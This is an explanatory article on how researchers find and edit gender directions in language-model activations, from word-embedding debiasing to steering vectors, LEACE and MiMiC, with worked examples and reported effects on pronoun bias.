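# Shifting gender representations in language models: methods, findings and unintended effects

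## What does it mean to shift a pronoun's representation?

A language model is a program that takes some text and gives a probability to every word that could come next. It represents the text as lists of numbers, some of which differ between text about women and text about men. Since about 2016, researchers have been changing such numbers, first in stored tables of word meanings and later inside models as they run. After such a change, a model that would have continued a sentence about a nurse with "she" may continue it with "he" or "they" instead. Some researchers do this to remove a stereotype, others to learn how the model stores gender, and many papers try to do both.

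In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) gave the prompt "The nurse said that" to GPT-2, a family of small English models that OpenAI released in 2019. The model assigned a probability of about 22.4% to "she" as the next word and about 3.1% to "he". When they replaced "nurse" with "man", "she" fell to 2.4% and "he" rose to 31.5%.

### From words to probabilities

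The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "The nurse said that" makes four. It looks up a list of numbers for each token in a table, and then passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe in detail. Attention gathers information from earlier tokens and writes it at the current one. The feedforward block then works on each token by itself. Neither part overwrites what it finds. Both add to it, as the equation in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) makes plain:

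list after this layer = list before it + attention's contribution + feedforward contribution

The running sum is called the residual stream, and the list of numbers for one token at one layer is called an activation. Because the stream is a sum, anything a researcher adds at an early layer stays in it through all the later layers, unless a later part of the model adds its opposite.

In the nurse sentence, only the second token bears on gender, but the model predicts the pronoun at the fourth, so information about gender has to move from one to the other. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, traced this kind of transfer in a tiny model with four layers and 67 million parameters (the numbers set during training). After "The princess lost", the model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. Working backwards from that prediction, they found that attention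 in the last layer copied something like femaleness from "princess" to "lost". When they switched off one small piece of that attention, the top prediction became "his". Male pronouns may be this model's default, since the pieces that produce "his" after "The prince lost" are not especially male, and running the princess sentence through those pieces alone also produced "his".

At the last token, the model turns its final activation into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Ferrando and colleagues point out that this step is linear, so every part of every layer contributes separately to each score. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to one.

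### What a shift does to the odds

Dividing one of these probabilities by another cancels the total, so the odds between "she" and "he" depend only on the gap between their scores. If "she" scores 1 above "he", the odds are e¹, or about 2.7 to 1 for "she". If a shift then lowers the gap by 3, "he" is 2 ahead and the odds are e², or about 7.4 to 1 for "he". A shift of this size multiplies the odds for "he" by about 20, whatever they were before.

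The same arithmetic run backwards gives the gaps in the GPT-2 example. Odds of 22.4 to 3.1 mean that "she" led by about 2.0 after "nurse"; after "man", "he" led by about 2.6. Changing one word in the text thus moved the gap by about 4.6, and an edit inside the model would have to move it just as far to have the same effect. The figures also hint at a difficulty. A push of 3 towards "she" would be more than enough to turn "The man said that" around, so an edit big enough to undo a stereotype can also disturb what the model gets right. (A "she" there is not strictly an error, of course. The man may have said something about a woman.)

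"They" complicates matters, because all the words share one total. Suppose for simplicity that the three pronouns are the only candidates, with invented scores of 2 for "she", 1 for "he" and 0 for "they":

| Edit | she | he | they |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Lower "she" by 3 | 9% | 67% | 24% |
| Lower "she" by 1.5 and raise "he" by 1.5 | 11% | 82% | 7% |

Both edits leave the odds of "he" over "she" at 7.4 to 1. But the probability of "they" nearly triples under the first edit and shrinks under the second, even though neither edit changes its score. Reporting only the ratio of "he" to "she" would hide this difference. Other words matter in a real model too, because "she" and "he" together had only about a quarter of the probability after "The nurse said that".

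### Which gender does a pronoun show?

It is inaccurate to say that the edit changed "the nurse's gender", because there is no actual nurse and "gender" has several meanings. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2019) distinguishes these meanings.

Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes that other words can agree with, as French classes "table" as feminine. Most linguists hold that English has no grammatical gender, though this is disputed. Lexical gender is part of a word's meaning, as in "mother" or "Mrs." It applies even when the word refers to no particular person, so "Every son loves his parents" uses "his". Social gender comes from people's expectations. Many people who hear "My cousin is a librarian" will assume that the cousin is a woman, though neither the grammar nor the meaning of "librarian" implies this.

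Like other work on language models, *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) uses plainer terms, calling lexical gender "factual" and social gender "stereotypical". Its test sentences "The woman is nice, isn't she" and "The nurse is nice, isn't she" end in the same pronoun, but only the meaning of "woman" justifies it, so the output alone reveals little about which kind of gender is involved. The distinction is not always clear. "Actress" is factually female, but "actor", as Cao and Daumé observe, is male by meaning in some varieties of English and only by association in others. Names are even harder to classify, and Veloso and Schütze count "Mary" as factual evidence of gender but concede that the inference can be wrong.

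A person's gender identity is also distinct from the pronouns used for them. Cao and Daumé describe the view that each person is the final authority on their own identity, and they give examples where the pronoun doesn't match it. Some men who perform in drag go by "she" on stage and "he" off it, and speakers misgender people by referring to them by a gender that is not theirs.

An English pronoun can reflect the factual gender of the noun it refers back to, a stereotype about that noun, or a speaker's choice of how to refer to a particular person. It cannot by itself establish who that person is. When a model writes "she" after "The nurse said that", the text supplies only the stereotype. In a language with grammatical gender, a pronoun may reflect only the class of the noun, which is one reason to be careful about applying English results to other languages.

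"They" is also ambiguous. Vig and colleagues measured it as a gender-neutral option but could not separate the singular from the plural, since "The accountant said that they need to pay taxes" may well refer to other people. An edit that raises the probability of "they" therefore does not show that the model now represents the nurse as a person who is neither a man nor a woman. The probability of "they" was also low. Across professions in sentences of the form "The X said that", the smallest GPT-2 model gave "they" between 0.2% and 4.2%, while "he" ranged from 1.1% to 31.8%.

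### Why intervene at all?

Researchers can study these representations without changing them, usually with a probe, a small classifier that learns to read a property such as gender from activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced many findings about what activations contain. It is less clear what conclusions those findings support. According to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), researchers have interpreted a probe's success in several ways, including as a sign of the activations' quality and of how easily the property can be extracted.

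A model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't use. A probe might read "female" from the activation at "nurse" with near-perfect accuracy even though the layers that choose the pronoun don't use that information. A probe may also succeed by learning the labels itself. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes earlier experiments in which probes often did well even on labels with no linguistic meaning, because activations hold so much information about word identity. The paper instead removed a property from the activations and measured how the model's behaviour changed. If the predictions stay the same, the model was presumably not relying on that property.

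Vig and colleagues ran GPT-2 on the sentence with "man" and recorded the value of a single neuron (one entry in the activation) at that word. They then ran the nurse sentence, changing only that neuron to the recorded value, and measured how much the ratio of "he" to "she" changed. They repeated this over 169 professions and 17 sentence patterns and found that a tiny fraction of the neurons, most of them in the first table and the first layer, had as large an effect as all the neurons together. To check that the association came from training, they also compared a trained small GPT-2 with a copy that had random parameters. Replacing the profession in the text with a word such as "man" or "woman" raised the ratio of the counter-stereotypical pronoun to the stereotypical one more than a hundredfold on average in the trained model, and by about 12% in the random copy.

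A successful edit is much better evidence than a probe's accuracy, but people can read too much into it as well. Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces of their model that were enough to produce "her" after "The princess lost", with a higher probability (0.895) than the whole model gave. But when they switched the supposedly irrelevant pieces partly on and off in the least favourable combinations, the probability fell below 0.0005, so the six pieces were not everything the model uses to produce the pronoun. A successful edit identifies something the model can use for this, but it may not identify everything the model does use.

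Edits can also have unexpected effects. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports an experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model from Anthropic. The researchers used sparse autoencoder features, which are directions that a second network finds as it learns to rebuild the model's activations from a few active parts. One feature seemed to track awareness of gender bias. Before the edit, the model's suggested endings to "I asked the nurse a question, and" used "she" three times and "he" twice. When the researchers set the feature to five times its usual maximum, the model wrote that the sentence typically takes a feminine pronoun and explained the stereotype. This is a single example, but it shows that amplifying a "bias awareness" feature does not necessarily even out the pronouns.

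### From word tables to running models

The idea of gender as a direction is older than these models. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a word embedding, a fixed table that holds one list of numbers for each word. Each list had 300 numbers, learned from Google News. Subtracting the list for "he" from the list for "she" gives a direction, and every other word lies somewhere along it. The occupations furthest towards "she" were "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and those furthest towards "he" were "maestro", "skipper" and "protege". The ordering agreed moderately well with American crowd workers' judgments of stereotypes (a correlation of 0.51). The choice of "she" and "he" mattered little, since one direction accounted for most of the differences across ten such pairs, including "woman" and "man".

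They then removed that direction from words that are not gendered by definition, but kept it in words like "queen". Crowd workers judged 19% of the table's 150 best "she is to he" analogies to be stereotyped before the change, and 6% after it. The counterpart of "doctor" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity hardly changed.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that most of the bias remained after the correction. They took the 1,000 words that had leaned most strongly male or female and had a program sort them into two groups using only the corrected word vectors. The groups matched the original leanings with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the correction. A classifier trained on 1,000 such words predicted the leanings of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% before. Removing the gender direction changes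 how close "nurse" is to "she", but it barely changes how close "nurse" is to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", so those words still cluster together. In their view, the direction is a good measure of a word's gender association but does not determine it. The objection also applies to language models, where an edit that balances "he" and "she" after "nurse" may leave a good deal of gender information that a test of pronouns would not detect.

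A fixed table gives "nurse" the same numbers in every sentence. In a model like GPT-2, the activation at "nurse" also depends on the words before it, so it differs between "My brother, a nurse" and "My sister, a nurse". Changing how the model represents a particular nurse therefore requires changing activations while the model runs. This is called steering, and the list of numbers used to change the activations is a steering vector. Early methods required either a search for each vector or labelled examples. In 2023, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues showed in *Activation Addition* that a steering vector could be computed by subtraction. They ran the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and took the difference between the activations at one layer. They then multiplied this difference by a chosen strength and added it to the residual stream while the model processed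 other text, leaving the model's parameters unchanged.

Their main tests used GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and keeps 1,600 numbers for each token. They made a vector from the word "weddings" and a blank prompt, then had the model continue "I went up to my friend and said". When they added the vector at the best layer, more than 90% of the continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% normally. They had to find the layer and the strength by trying many values. None of these tests concerned gender, but the method isn't specific to weddings, and it is easy to write a pair of prompts about a woman and a man.

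## How is a gender direction found and applied?

To steer a model's representation of gender, a researcher has to choose which line in activation space counts as the gender direction, and then decide how far to move an activation along it. Published methods often combine both choices under a single name, so this section uses one small invented example to explain them all. Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose they contained only two, and that the average activation was (2, 3) for text about women and (−2, 0) for text about men. Suppose also that a researcher wants to edit an activation of (1, 2) at the word "nurse".

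### Starting from the pronouns

The most direct route begins at the end of the model. For every token in its vocabulary the model stores an output vector. To score a token, it multiplies that vector with the final activation, entry by entry, and adds up the products. (This operation is a dot product, written with a dot.) The gap between the two pronouns' scores is then

score("she") − score("he") = (output vector of "she" − output vector of "he") · final activation

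The difference in brackets is a gender direction. Moving the final activation a distance s along it changes the gap by exactly s times the vector's length. GPT-2 favoured "she" over "he" by about 2.0 after "The nurse said that", so dividing 2.0 by the length gives the size of the smallest edit that would make the two pronouns equally likely.

The exactness holds only for the final activation. At an earlier layer, the remaining attention and feedforward blocks still change the activation, and the direction that separates two output words may not be the one the model uses to represent the gender of "nurse". The vector also overlaps with the output vectors of other words, so moving the activation along it can change the scores of "her", "they" and many others. It is also based on only one pair of words. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) criticizes the same practice in word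 embeddings, where the difference between "he" and "she" plays a similar role. Researchers choose such pairs by intuition, but the paper's experiments found gender information spread over dozens to hundreds of directions.

### Averaging over texts

A broader method collects many texts about women and many about men, records the activation at one layer for each, and subtracts the averages:

v = average activation for texts about women − average activation for texts about men

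*Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) describes this difference in means as the most widely used way to make a steering vector. In the example, the difference is (2, 3) − (−2, 0) = (4, 3), which has length 5. Dividing by the length gives the unit direction u = (0.8, 0.6), and the dot product of any activation with u gives its position along the line. The "nurse" activation, (1, 2), lies at 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.0. The feminine mean lies at 3.4, the masculine mean at −1.6, and the midpoint between them at 0.9. This "nurse" is therefore on the feminine side, but closer to the midpoint than the average text about a woman.

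Averaging cancels random variation within each group of texts, but not other systematic differences between the groups. If the texts about women mention hospitals more often, the vector will also partly represent hospitals. Using pairs of texts that differ only in their gendered words reduces this problem, but it can't remove the model's own associations with those words.

The vector can also track the model's behaviour unevenly. Cyberey and colleagues asked eight open models, with 1.8 to 13 billion parameters, which gender a sentence indicated. They then compared each sentence's position along the vector with the model's preference for feminine over masculine answers. The correlation was 0.96 in one model but only 0.69 in Qwen-7B, where some sentences that the model itself treated as male had positions on the female side. (Their own variant gives more weight to the prompts on which the model's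 preference is strongest.)

### Training a probe, and removing what it finds

A probe takes the same labelled activations and learns weights w and a constant b so that

probability of "feminine" = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

fits the labels as well as possible. The weights w are then the direction. They often differ from the difference in means, because a probe discounts entries that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to gender. Suppose that within each group the first number has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1. A good probe divides each entry of (4, 3) by its variance and ends up pointing along (1, 3). This is the better direction for telling the groups apart. It is a worse one to remove.

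To see why, take out of every activation its component along (1, 3). The feminine mean moves to (0.9, −0.3) and the masculine mean to (−1.8, 0.6), which are still about 2.8 apart, so a new probe can read gender from what remains. Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, the method of *Null It Out*, accepts this and repeats the process. It trains a linear classifier, removes its direction with

x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w

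and then trains another on the result, until no linear classifier does better than guessing the commoner label. In the two-number example, the second round removes the only direction left and reduces every activation to (0, 0). Gender is gone, along with everything else.

Real activations have more dimensions to spare, but repeated projection still removes more than it needs to. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection (INLP) on word vectors, which reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words from 100% to 49.3%. A small nonlinear network could still tell them apart with 85.0% accuracy. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) showed that one projection along the difference in means protected against linear classifiers about as well as those 35 rounds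 and disturbed the words' nearest neighbours less, although INLP did better on one test of biased word associations.

The example explains the single projection's success. Taking the component along u out of both means sends them to the same point, (−0.72, 0.96), and once the averages coincide a linear classifier has nothing to work with. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, had reached a related result by treating erasure as a game. One player trains a linear classifier with weights θ to predict gender, and the other picks a projection P that removes k directions and makes the classifier's loss as large as possible:

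min over θ, max over P, of the total loss of θ·(Px)

They proved that when the classifier is a linear regression, the direction to remove is the covariance between activations and labels. With two groups and centred data, this is again the difference in means, whereas INLP's first step removes the regression weights. The game has no such formula for ordinary classifiers, so their method, R-LACE, loosens the restriction on P and improves the two players in turn. It needs to remove far fewer directions than INLP, but the researcher has to choose k in advance and the search is slow.

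### LEACE

Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, replaces the search with a formula. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, for any of the usual convex loss functions, if and only if the groups have the same average activation. They then found the affine edit that makes these averages equal while changing the activations least in mean squared distance. This edit subtracts the overall mean, rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions, picks out the part that correlates with the label, undoes the rescaling, and subtracts the result from the original activation.

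With two groups this becomes quite simple. Write d for the difference in means and w for the same difference adjusted for spread, which is (1, 3) in the example:

x′ = x − [w·(x − μ) / w·d] d

LEACE thus uses a probe-like w to measure how far an activation is from the overall mean, but moves the activation along the difference in means. If the groups are equally large, μ is (0, 1.5), the fraction is 2.5/13, and "nurse" moves from (1, 2) to about (0.23, 1.42). When the concept has two values, LEACE removes at most one direction of the rescaled space, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out. Belrose and colleagues found LEACE about a hundred times faster than R-LACE on activations from Google's 2018 model BERT.

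The main weakness of a linear method is that equal averages do not mean equal distributions, and a nonlinear network can use the remaining differences in shape. Even a linear score can keep some information about the group. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that equal means do not guarantee chance performance when the test is how well a score ranks members of one group above members of the other. Suppose the scores in one group are −1, −1, −1 and 3, and those in the other are all 0. Both groups average 0, but a random member of the second group outranks a random member of the first three times out of four.

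### Features from a sparse autoencoder

All of these methods except the first need texts that someone has sorted by gender. A sparse autoencoder does without the sorting, at least during training. In the form that Singh (2025), in *Theoretical and Empirical Advances in Steering Neural Language Models*, sets out, it computes

a = ReLU(W_in x + b_in)

x̂ = W_out a + b_out

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training brings the rebuilt activation x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of a at or near zero. The list a is longer than x, so the autoencoder has more features than the activation has numbers, and each feature has its own direction, a column of W_out. A researcher looks for a feature that becomes active on text about women and edits the activation by adding

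(new feature value − old feature value) × feature direction

Labels come back in at this point, because someone has to decide what the feature represents.

A sparse autoencoder is trained to rebuild activations from few parts, which does not guarantee that each part corresponds to one concept. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, argue that a feature may mix several concepts and that different training runs may produce different features. Steering with a "female" feature could then also change age or occupation, for example. They instead train on the differences between the activations of paired texts. "Pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in three of their five words, and explaining only the differences is easier than explaining everything.

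They prove that this recovers single concepts, provided that the model stores concepts linearly and that the pairs vary them in enough combinations. The second condition is demanding for gender. If every pair that swaps a woman for a man also swaps a nurse for a pilot, the method cannot separate gender from occupation. (A further approach, which searches for the direction whose replacement most changes the model's output, avoids labelling activations but has to run the model many times.)

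### How far to move

Once a researcher has a direction, the simplest edit adds a fixed multiple c of the steering vector:

x′ = x + c v

With v = (4, 3) and c = −1, "nurse" goes from (1, 2) to (−3, −1), which lies at −3.0 along u, past the masculine mean at −1.6. The edit moves every activation by 5, the distance between the two means. "Nurse" started 1.4 short of the feminine mean, so it ends 1.4 beyond the masculine one.

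A smaller c does not solve this. Reaching the midpoint takes 0.22 of the vector for "nurse" and 0.5 for an activation at the feminine mean, so any fixed dose is too large for some inputs or too small for others. Cyberey and colleagues give this as their reason for scaling the edit to each input. Their version adds λ times the activation's own component along the vector, and with λ = −1 it becomes a projection:

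x′ = x − (x·u) u

"Nurse" loses its 2.0 along u and becomes (−0.6, 0.8). An affine edit uses the same formula with a target t, so that the activation ends at t instead of zero:

x′ = x − (x·u − t) u

If t is the midpoint, 0.9, "nurse" becomes (0.12, 1.34). The table gives positions along u for four starting points.

| Activation | Before | Subtract (4, 3) | Project out | Affine edit to midpoint |
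|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine mean (2, 3) | 3.4 | −1.6 | 0 | 0.9 |
| "Nurse" (1, 2) | 2.0 | −3.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Midpoint (0, 1.5) | 0.9 | −4.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Masculine mean (−2, 0) | −1.6 | −6.6 | 0 | 0.9 |

Projection and the affine edit use the same direction and both erase the differences between the rows, but they set neutral at different points. Zero along u is 1.6 from the masculine mean and 3.4 from the feminine one, so projecting "nurse" to zero makes its activation more like that of text about a man. Zero is just the origin of the activation space and has no particular connection to gender. If every activation in the example were larger by (10, 10), the two means would lie at 17.4 and 12.4, and projecting to zero would move activations far outside the range the model normally produces.

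In early trials for *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that zeroing directions for race and gender worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. They suspect that Gemma-3's unusually large activations made it more sensitive. An affine edit to the midpoint kept the Gemma-3 models usable, and Karvonen and Marks adopted it for their hiring experiments.

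Their method also divides each entry of the difference in means by that entry's standard deviation before fixing the direction. This scaling reduced the loss of general ability in Gemma-3, but it also means that the edit no longer runs exactly along the difference in means. In the example, with the uneven spread and groups of equal size, the scaled direction is about (0.65, 0.76), and the group averages are still about 1.1 apart after the edit, down from 5. A linear probe could still find gender, so the edit is not an erasure in the LEACE sense.

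### Matching the other group

Erasure and midpoint edits don't move activations toward either gender. A researcher who wants the model to treat the nurse as a man needs activations that resemble those from text about men. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) looked for the affine edit that achieves this with the least change while leaving activations from text about men unaltered. If only the means have to match, that edit adds the masculine mean minus the feminine mean to every activation from text about women. In the example above, this is the subtraction of (4, 3) that overshot.

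Applied to the whole feminine group, the subtraction moves the group's average exactly onto the masculine mean and preserves each activation's distance from the group's average. "Nurse" was less feminine than most text about women, so it ends up more masculine than most text about men. This overshoot is reasonable if the edit is meant to turn one group into the other, but odd if a researcher wanted to remove a stereotype from one sentence.

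Their second edit also matches the covariance, meaning how widely the numbers spread and how they vary together. They call it MiMiC, for "minimally modified counterfactuals":

x′ = W (x − feminine mean) + masculine mean

W = F^(−1/2) (F^(1/2) M F^(1/2))^(1/2) F^(−1/2)

Here F and M are the covariance matrices of the feminine and masculine groups. If the two groups have the same spread, W changes nothing and MiMiC reduces to matching the means. Suppose instead that the first number spreads twice as widely in text about women as in text about men, and the second spreads equally in both. W halves deviations in the first number. "Nurse" deviates from the feminine mean by (−1, −1). W changes this deviation to (−0.5, −1), so "nurse" moves to (−2.5, −1), which is −2.6 along u.

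Gonen and Goldberg objected that words with the same gender leaning still cluster together after earlier corrections. Matching the spread partly answers this objection. Singh and colleagues proved that after MiMiC, two activations from the same group are, on average, no closer than two from different groups. Local clusters could still exist even if this holds on average, so they also checked the nearest neighbours of 1,000 short biographies. About 52% of the closest 128 neighbours shared the biography's gender, which is what chance would give.

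Matching means and covariances works whatever the shape of the data, but it makes the whole distributions equal only if the data are Gaussian (bell-shaped). *MidSteer* (2026) is therefore only partly right to object that the method rests on Gaussian assumptions. A more practical difficulty is that the edit applies to only one group, so it requires knowing which group each text belongs to. Singh and colleagues trained a small network to predict this, and it was right 96.8% of the time on biographies. Its mistakes cause the method to edit some activations it should leave alone and miss others it should edit. The method also sorts every text into one of two groups.

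Singh and colleagues tested both methods by predicting people's professions from the biographies and measuring how much the rate of correct predictions differed between women and men in the same profession. On GPT-2, this gap fell from 0.168 to 0.094 when they matched the means and to 0.070 with MiMiC. On Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, it fell from 0.143 to 0.139 with matched means and to 0.085 with MiMiC. MiMiC lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points.

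However, they retrained the profession classifier on the edited activations, whereas steering leaves the layers after the edit unchanged. A frozen classifier is therefore a closer analogy for steering. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) trained the classifier once on unedited activations and then froze it, and the ranking reversed. On BERT, MiMiC left a gap of 0.154 and an accuracy of 74.0%, against 0.109 and 78.2% for matching the means. The order was the same on two larger models. Retraining also affects the results for LEACE, but in the opposite direction. Belrose and colleagues report that LEACE cut the gap on BERT from 0.198 to 0.084, and that refitting the profession classifier raised it to 0.158.

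Simai and colleagues also tried to recover the original gender after steering Llama-2-7B towards the other one, and found that steering had made the original gender easier to detect. A newly trained nonlinear probe identified it with 78.1% accuracy from the unedited activations, 89.1% after MiMiC, 93.8% after matching the means and 99.3% after simple addition.

The example suggests a reason. An activation at the midpoint, (0, 1.5), could come from either group. If it comes from text about a woman, subtracting (4, 3) moves it to −4.1 along u. If it comes from text about a man, adding (4, 3) moves it to 5.9. Two identical activations are now 10 apart, and a probe can separate them by learning that the labels have switched sides. The paper's own nonlinear method, an autoencoder that rebuilds the activation from a gender-free code plus a chosen gender, lowered the figure to 63.3%. But it also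 reduced a probe's accuracy at predicting professions from 56.2% to 49.5%, whereas matching the means had left that accuracy unchanged.

### Which layers and which tokens?

When a model continues "The nurse said that", editing the last token's final activation affects the choice of pronoun but not the rest of the sentence. Editing the activation at "nurse" in an early layer changes the information that attention can copy to later tokens, so it may affect everything the model later infers about the nurse.

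Researchers differ in which tokens and layers they use to find a gender direction and which they edit. Cyberey and colleagues measure activations at the last token of each prompt and compute one candidate vector per layer. They skip the 5% of layers closest to the output and keep the vector that best separates feminine from masculine prompts. Then they edit every token, but only at the layer the vector came from. Karvonen and Marks average activations over all tokens to compute their directions, then edit every token at every layer. Simai and colleagues edit only the activation that goes into the output step, and repeat this for each new word. They avoid earlier layers because attention can still carry gender information over from unedited tokens, which partly undoes the edit.

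Projections and affine edits are easier to use throughout a model than a fixed vector is. A fixed vector added at ten layers accumulates in the residual stream, whereas projecting twice along the same direction has the same effect as projecting once.

When several layers are edited, each edit changes the activations that reach the next layer, so a direction measured in the unedited model may no longer fit. Belrose and colleagues therefore fit and apply LEACE at the first layer, run the edited activations through to the second, and repeat the process at each layer in turn. They say INLP can't be used this way because it removes so many dimensions that editing several layers turns the output into gibberish.

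The test of the layer-by-layer procedure used parts of speech, such as noun and verb, rather than gender. In a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, removing random directions left the prediction error at 0.69 bits per byte of text, while LEACE raised it to 1.73. An older erasure method that ignores correlations between the activation's entries raised it to 3.24, which is worse than guessing each token from its overall frequency (2.90). Both methods removed the same linear information, so a researcher using only the older one would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

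## How much does an edit change the model's pronouns and stereotypes?

Moving an activation to a chosen position is only useful if the model's output changes as intended. *Gender Vectors in ROME's Latent Space*, an informal experiment on first names, is the simplest demonstration. It uses GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and ROME, an editing method that changes a model's stored parameters instead of steering it as it runs. ROME's inventors designed it to overwrite facts, for instance so that a model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It calculates what one feedforward block must output to make the false answer likely, then alters the block's parameters to produce that output. The change in the block's output is a list of about 4,000 numbers.

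The author took 500 female and 500 male names, gave the model text such as "Name: Brittany. Gender:", and computed the edit that would flip each answer. A linear classifier trained on 70% of these edits distinguished female-to-male from male-to-female edits with 100% accuracy on the other 30%. This accuracy is less surprising given that every female-to-male edit, whatever the name, came from a search for numbers that make "male" likely after nearly the same words.

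A single vector also worked on new names, which is more informative. The author searched for the list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, that the classifier would most confidently label as a female-to-male edit. (For a linear classifier, the best list is the sign of each weight, written as 1 or −1.) Adding this vector changed the answer for "Ani" from female to male and left "David" male. Subtracting it made "David" female. The vector failed only on "Sabrina", and the author could not explain why. The post doesn't give the number of new names, so the failure rate is unknown. The prompt also asked for the gender directly. In the sample for "Ani", the model went on to give a birth date and a birthplace without using a pronoun, so we don't know whether it would have written "he".

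### From gender words to pronouns and jobs

Cyberey and colleagues also asked for gender outright, but they measured the answer as a probability and then tried the same vector on other tasks. For each sentence they gave their eight models, they computed a disparity score from the next word's probabilities:

s = P(feminine words) − P(masculine words)

The feminine words include "female", "woman" and "she". A score of 1 means the model is certain to answer with a feminine word, and −1 means it is certain to answer with a masculine one. ChatGPT had written the sentences for an earlier dataset, using adjectives that people associate with one gender. Most sentences also contained words that are gendered by definition, and Cyberey and colleagues replaced these with neutral words in half the dataset.

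They sorted the prompts by the model's own scores, so they needed no human labels. Prompts above 0.05 counted as feminine, those below −0.05 as masculine, and the rest as neutral. The feminine side of the vector is a weighted average:

feminine side = sum of s × (activation − neutral mean) / sum of s

A prompt that scores 0.9 therefore counts nine times as much as one that scores 0.1. They computed the masculine side in the same way, scaled both sides to length 1, and subtracted one from the other. Without the scaling, the neutral mean would cancel out, as in an ordinary difference in means. Scaling also gives the two sides equal influence even if one lies further from neutral. In the two-number example, with group averages of (2, 3) and (−2, 0), if neutral prompts averaged (0, 0), the sides would be (0.55, 0.83) and (−1, 0). The vector would then be (1.55, 0.83), which points in a noticeably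 different direction from the ordinary difference in means, (4, 3).

*Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*, published in November 2025, applies this vector as an affine edit with a target λ. To reduce bias, it sets λ to 0, which makes the edit a plain projection. The bias score is the root mean square of the disparity scores on 1,600 new prompts, so feminine and masculine leanings can't cancel out.

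| Model | Before | Difference in means | Weighted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

The weighted vector matched or beat the difference in means in seven of the eight models, but its effect varied widely. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that an edit works better when positions along the vector correlate strongly with the disparity scores. This correlation can't fully explain the variation, because it was 0.98 in both Mistral-Nemo-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, yet the edit nearly eliminated the disparity score in one and only halved it in the other. The effect may also vary because the neutral mean affects only the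 vector's direction. The edit moves activations to zero, which in some models may be some distance from where neutral prompts lie.

A lower bias score is also not purely an improvement, because when a sentence mentions a woman, the correct answer, "female", raises the score. Mistral-Nemo's score of 0.02 on this mixture of prompts means that it hardly favoured either gender, even where the text stated one. The score would also fall if the edit made all gender words unlikely, and it doesn't measure whether a probe could still detect gender in the activations.

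Tests on other tasks come closer to ordinary use. Cyberey and colleagues took 1,200 sentences with a missing pronoun from the Winogenerated dataset. In one, a surgeon assures a patient that he, she or they will do the best possible job. The prompt offered a masculine, a feminine and a neutral pronoun, and the researchers rescaled the three probabilities to add up to one. In Qwen-1.8B, with λ near 0, the neutral pronoun had the highest average probability, and the other two were roughly equal. Raising λ favoured feminine pronouns and lowering it favoured masculine ones, while large values in either direction made the neutral pronoun less likely. These are averages, so some sentences could still favour "he" and others "she".

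For the second task, they asked Qwen-1.8B what job a named person had in one of nine industries, using 100 feminine, 100 masculine and 100 gender-neutral names. Before the edit, the answers for feminine and masculine names differed most for "software engineer" and "product manager" in technology, and for "nurse" and "doctor" in healthcare. Projection narrowed the gap for most of the common job titles, and the model gave neutral titles such as "healthcare professional" to masculine names more often. Only the names in these questions hinted at gender, so the vector had captured more than explicit gender words.

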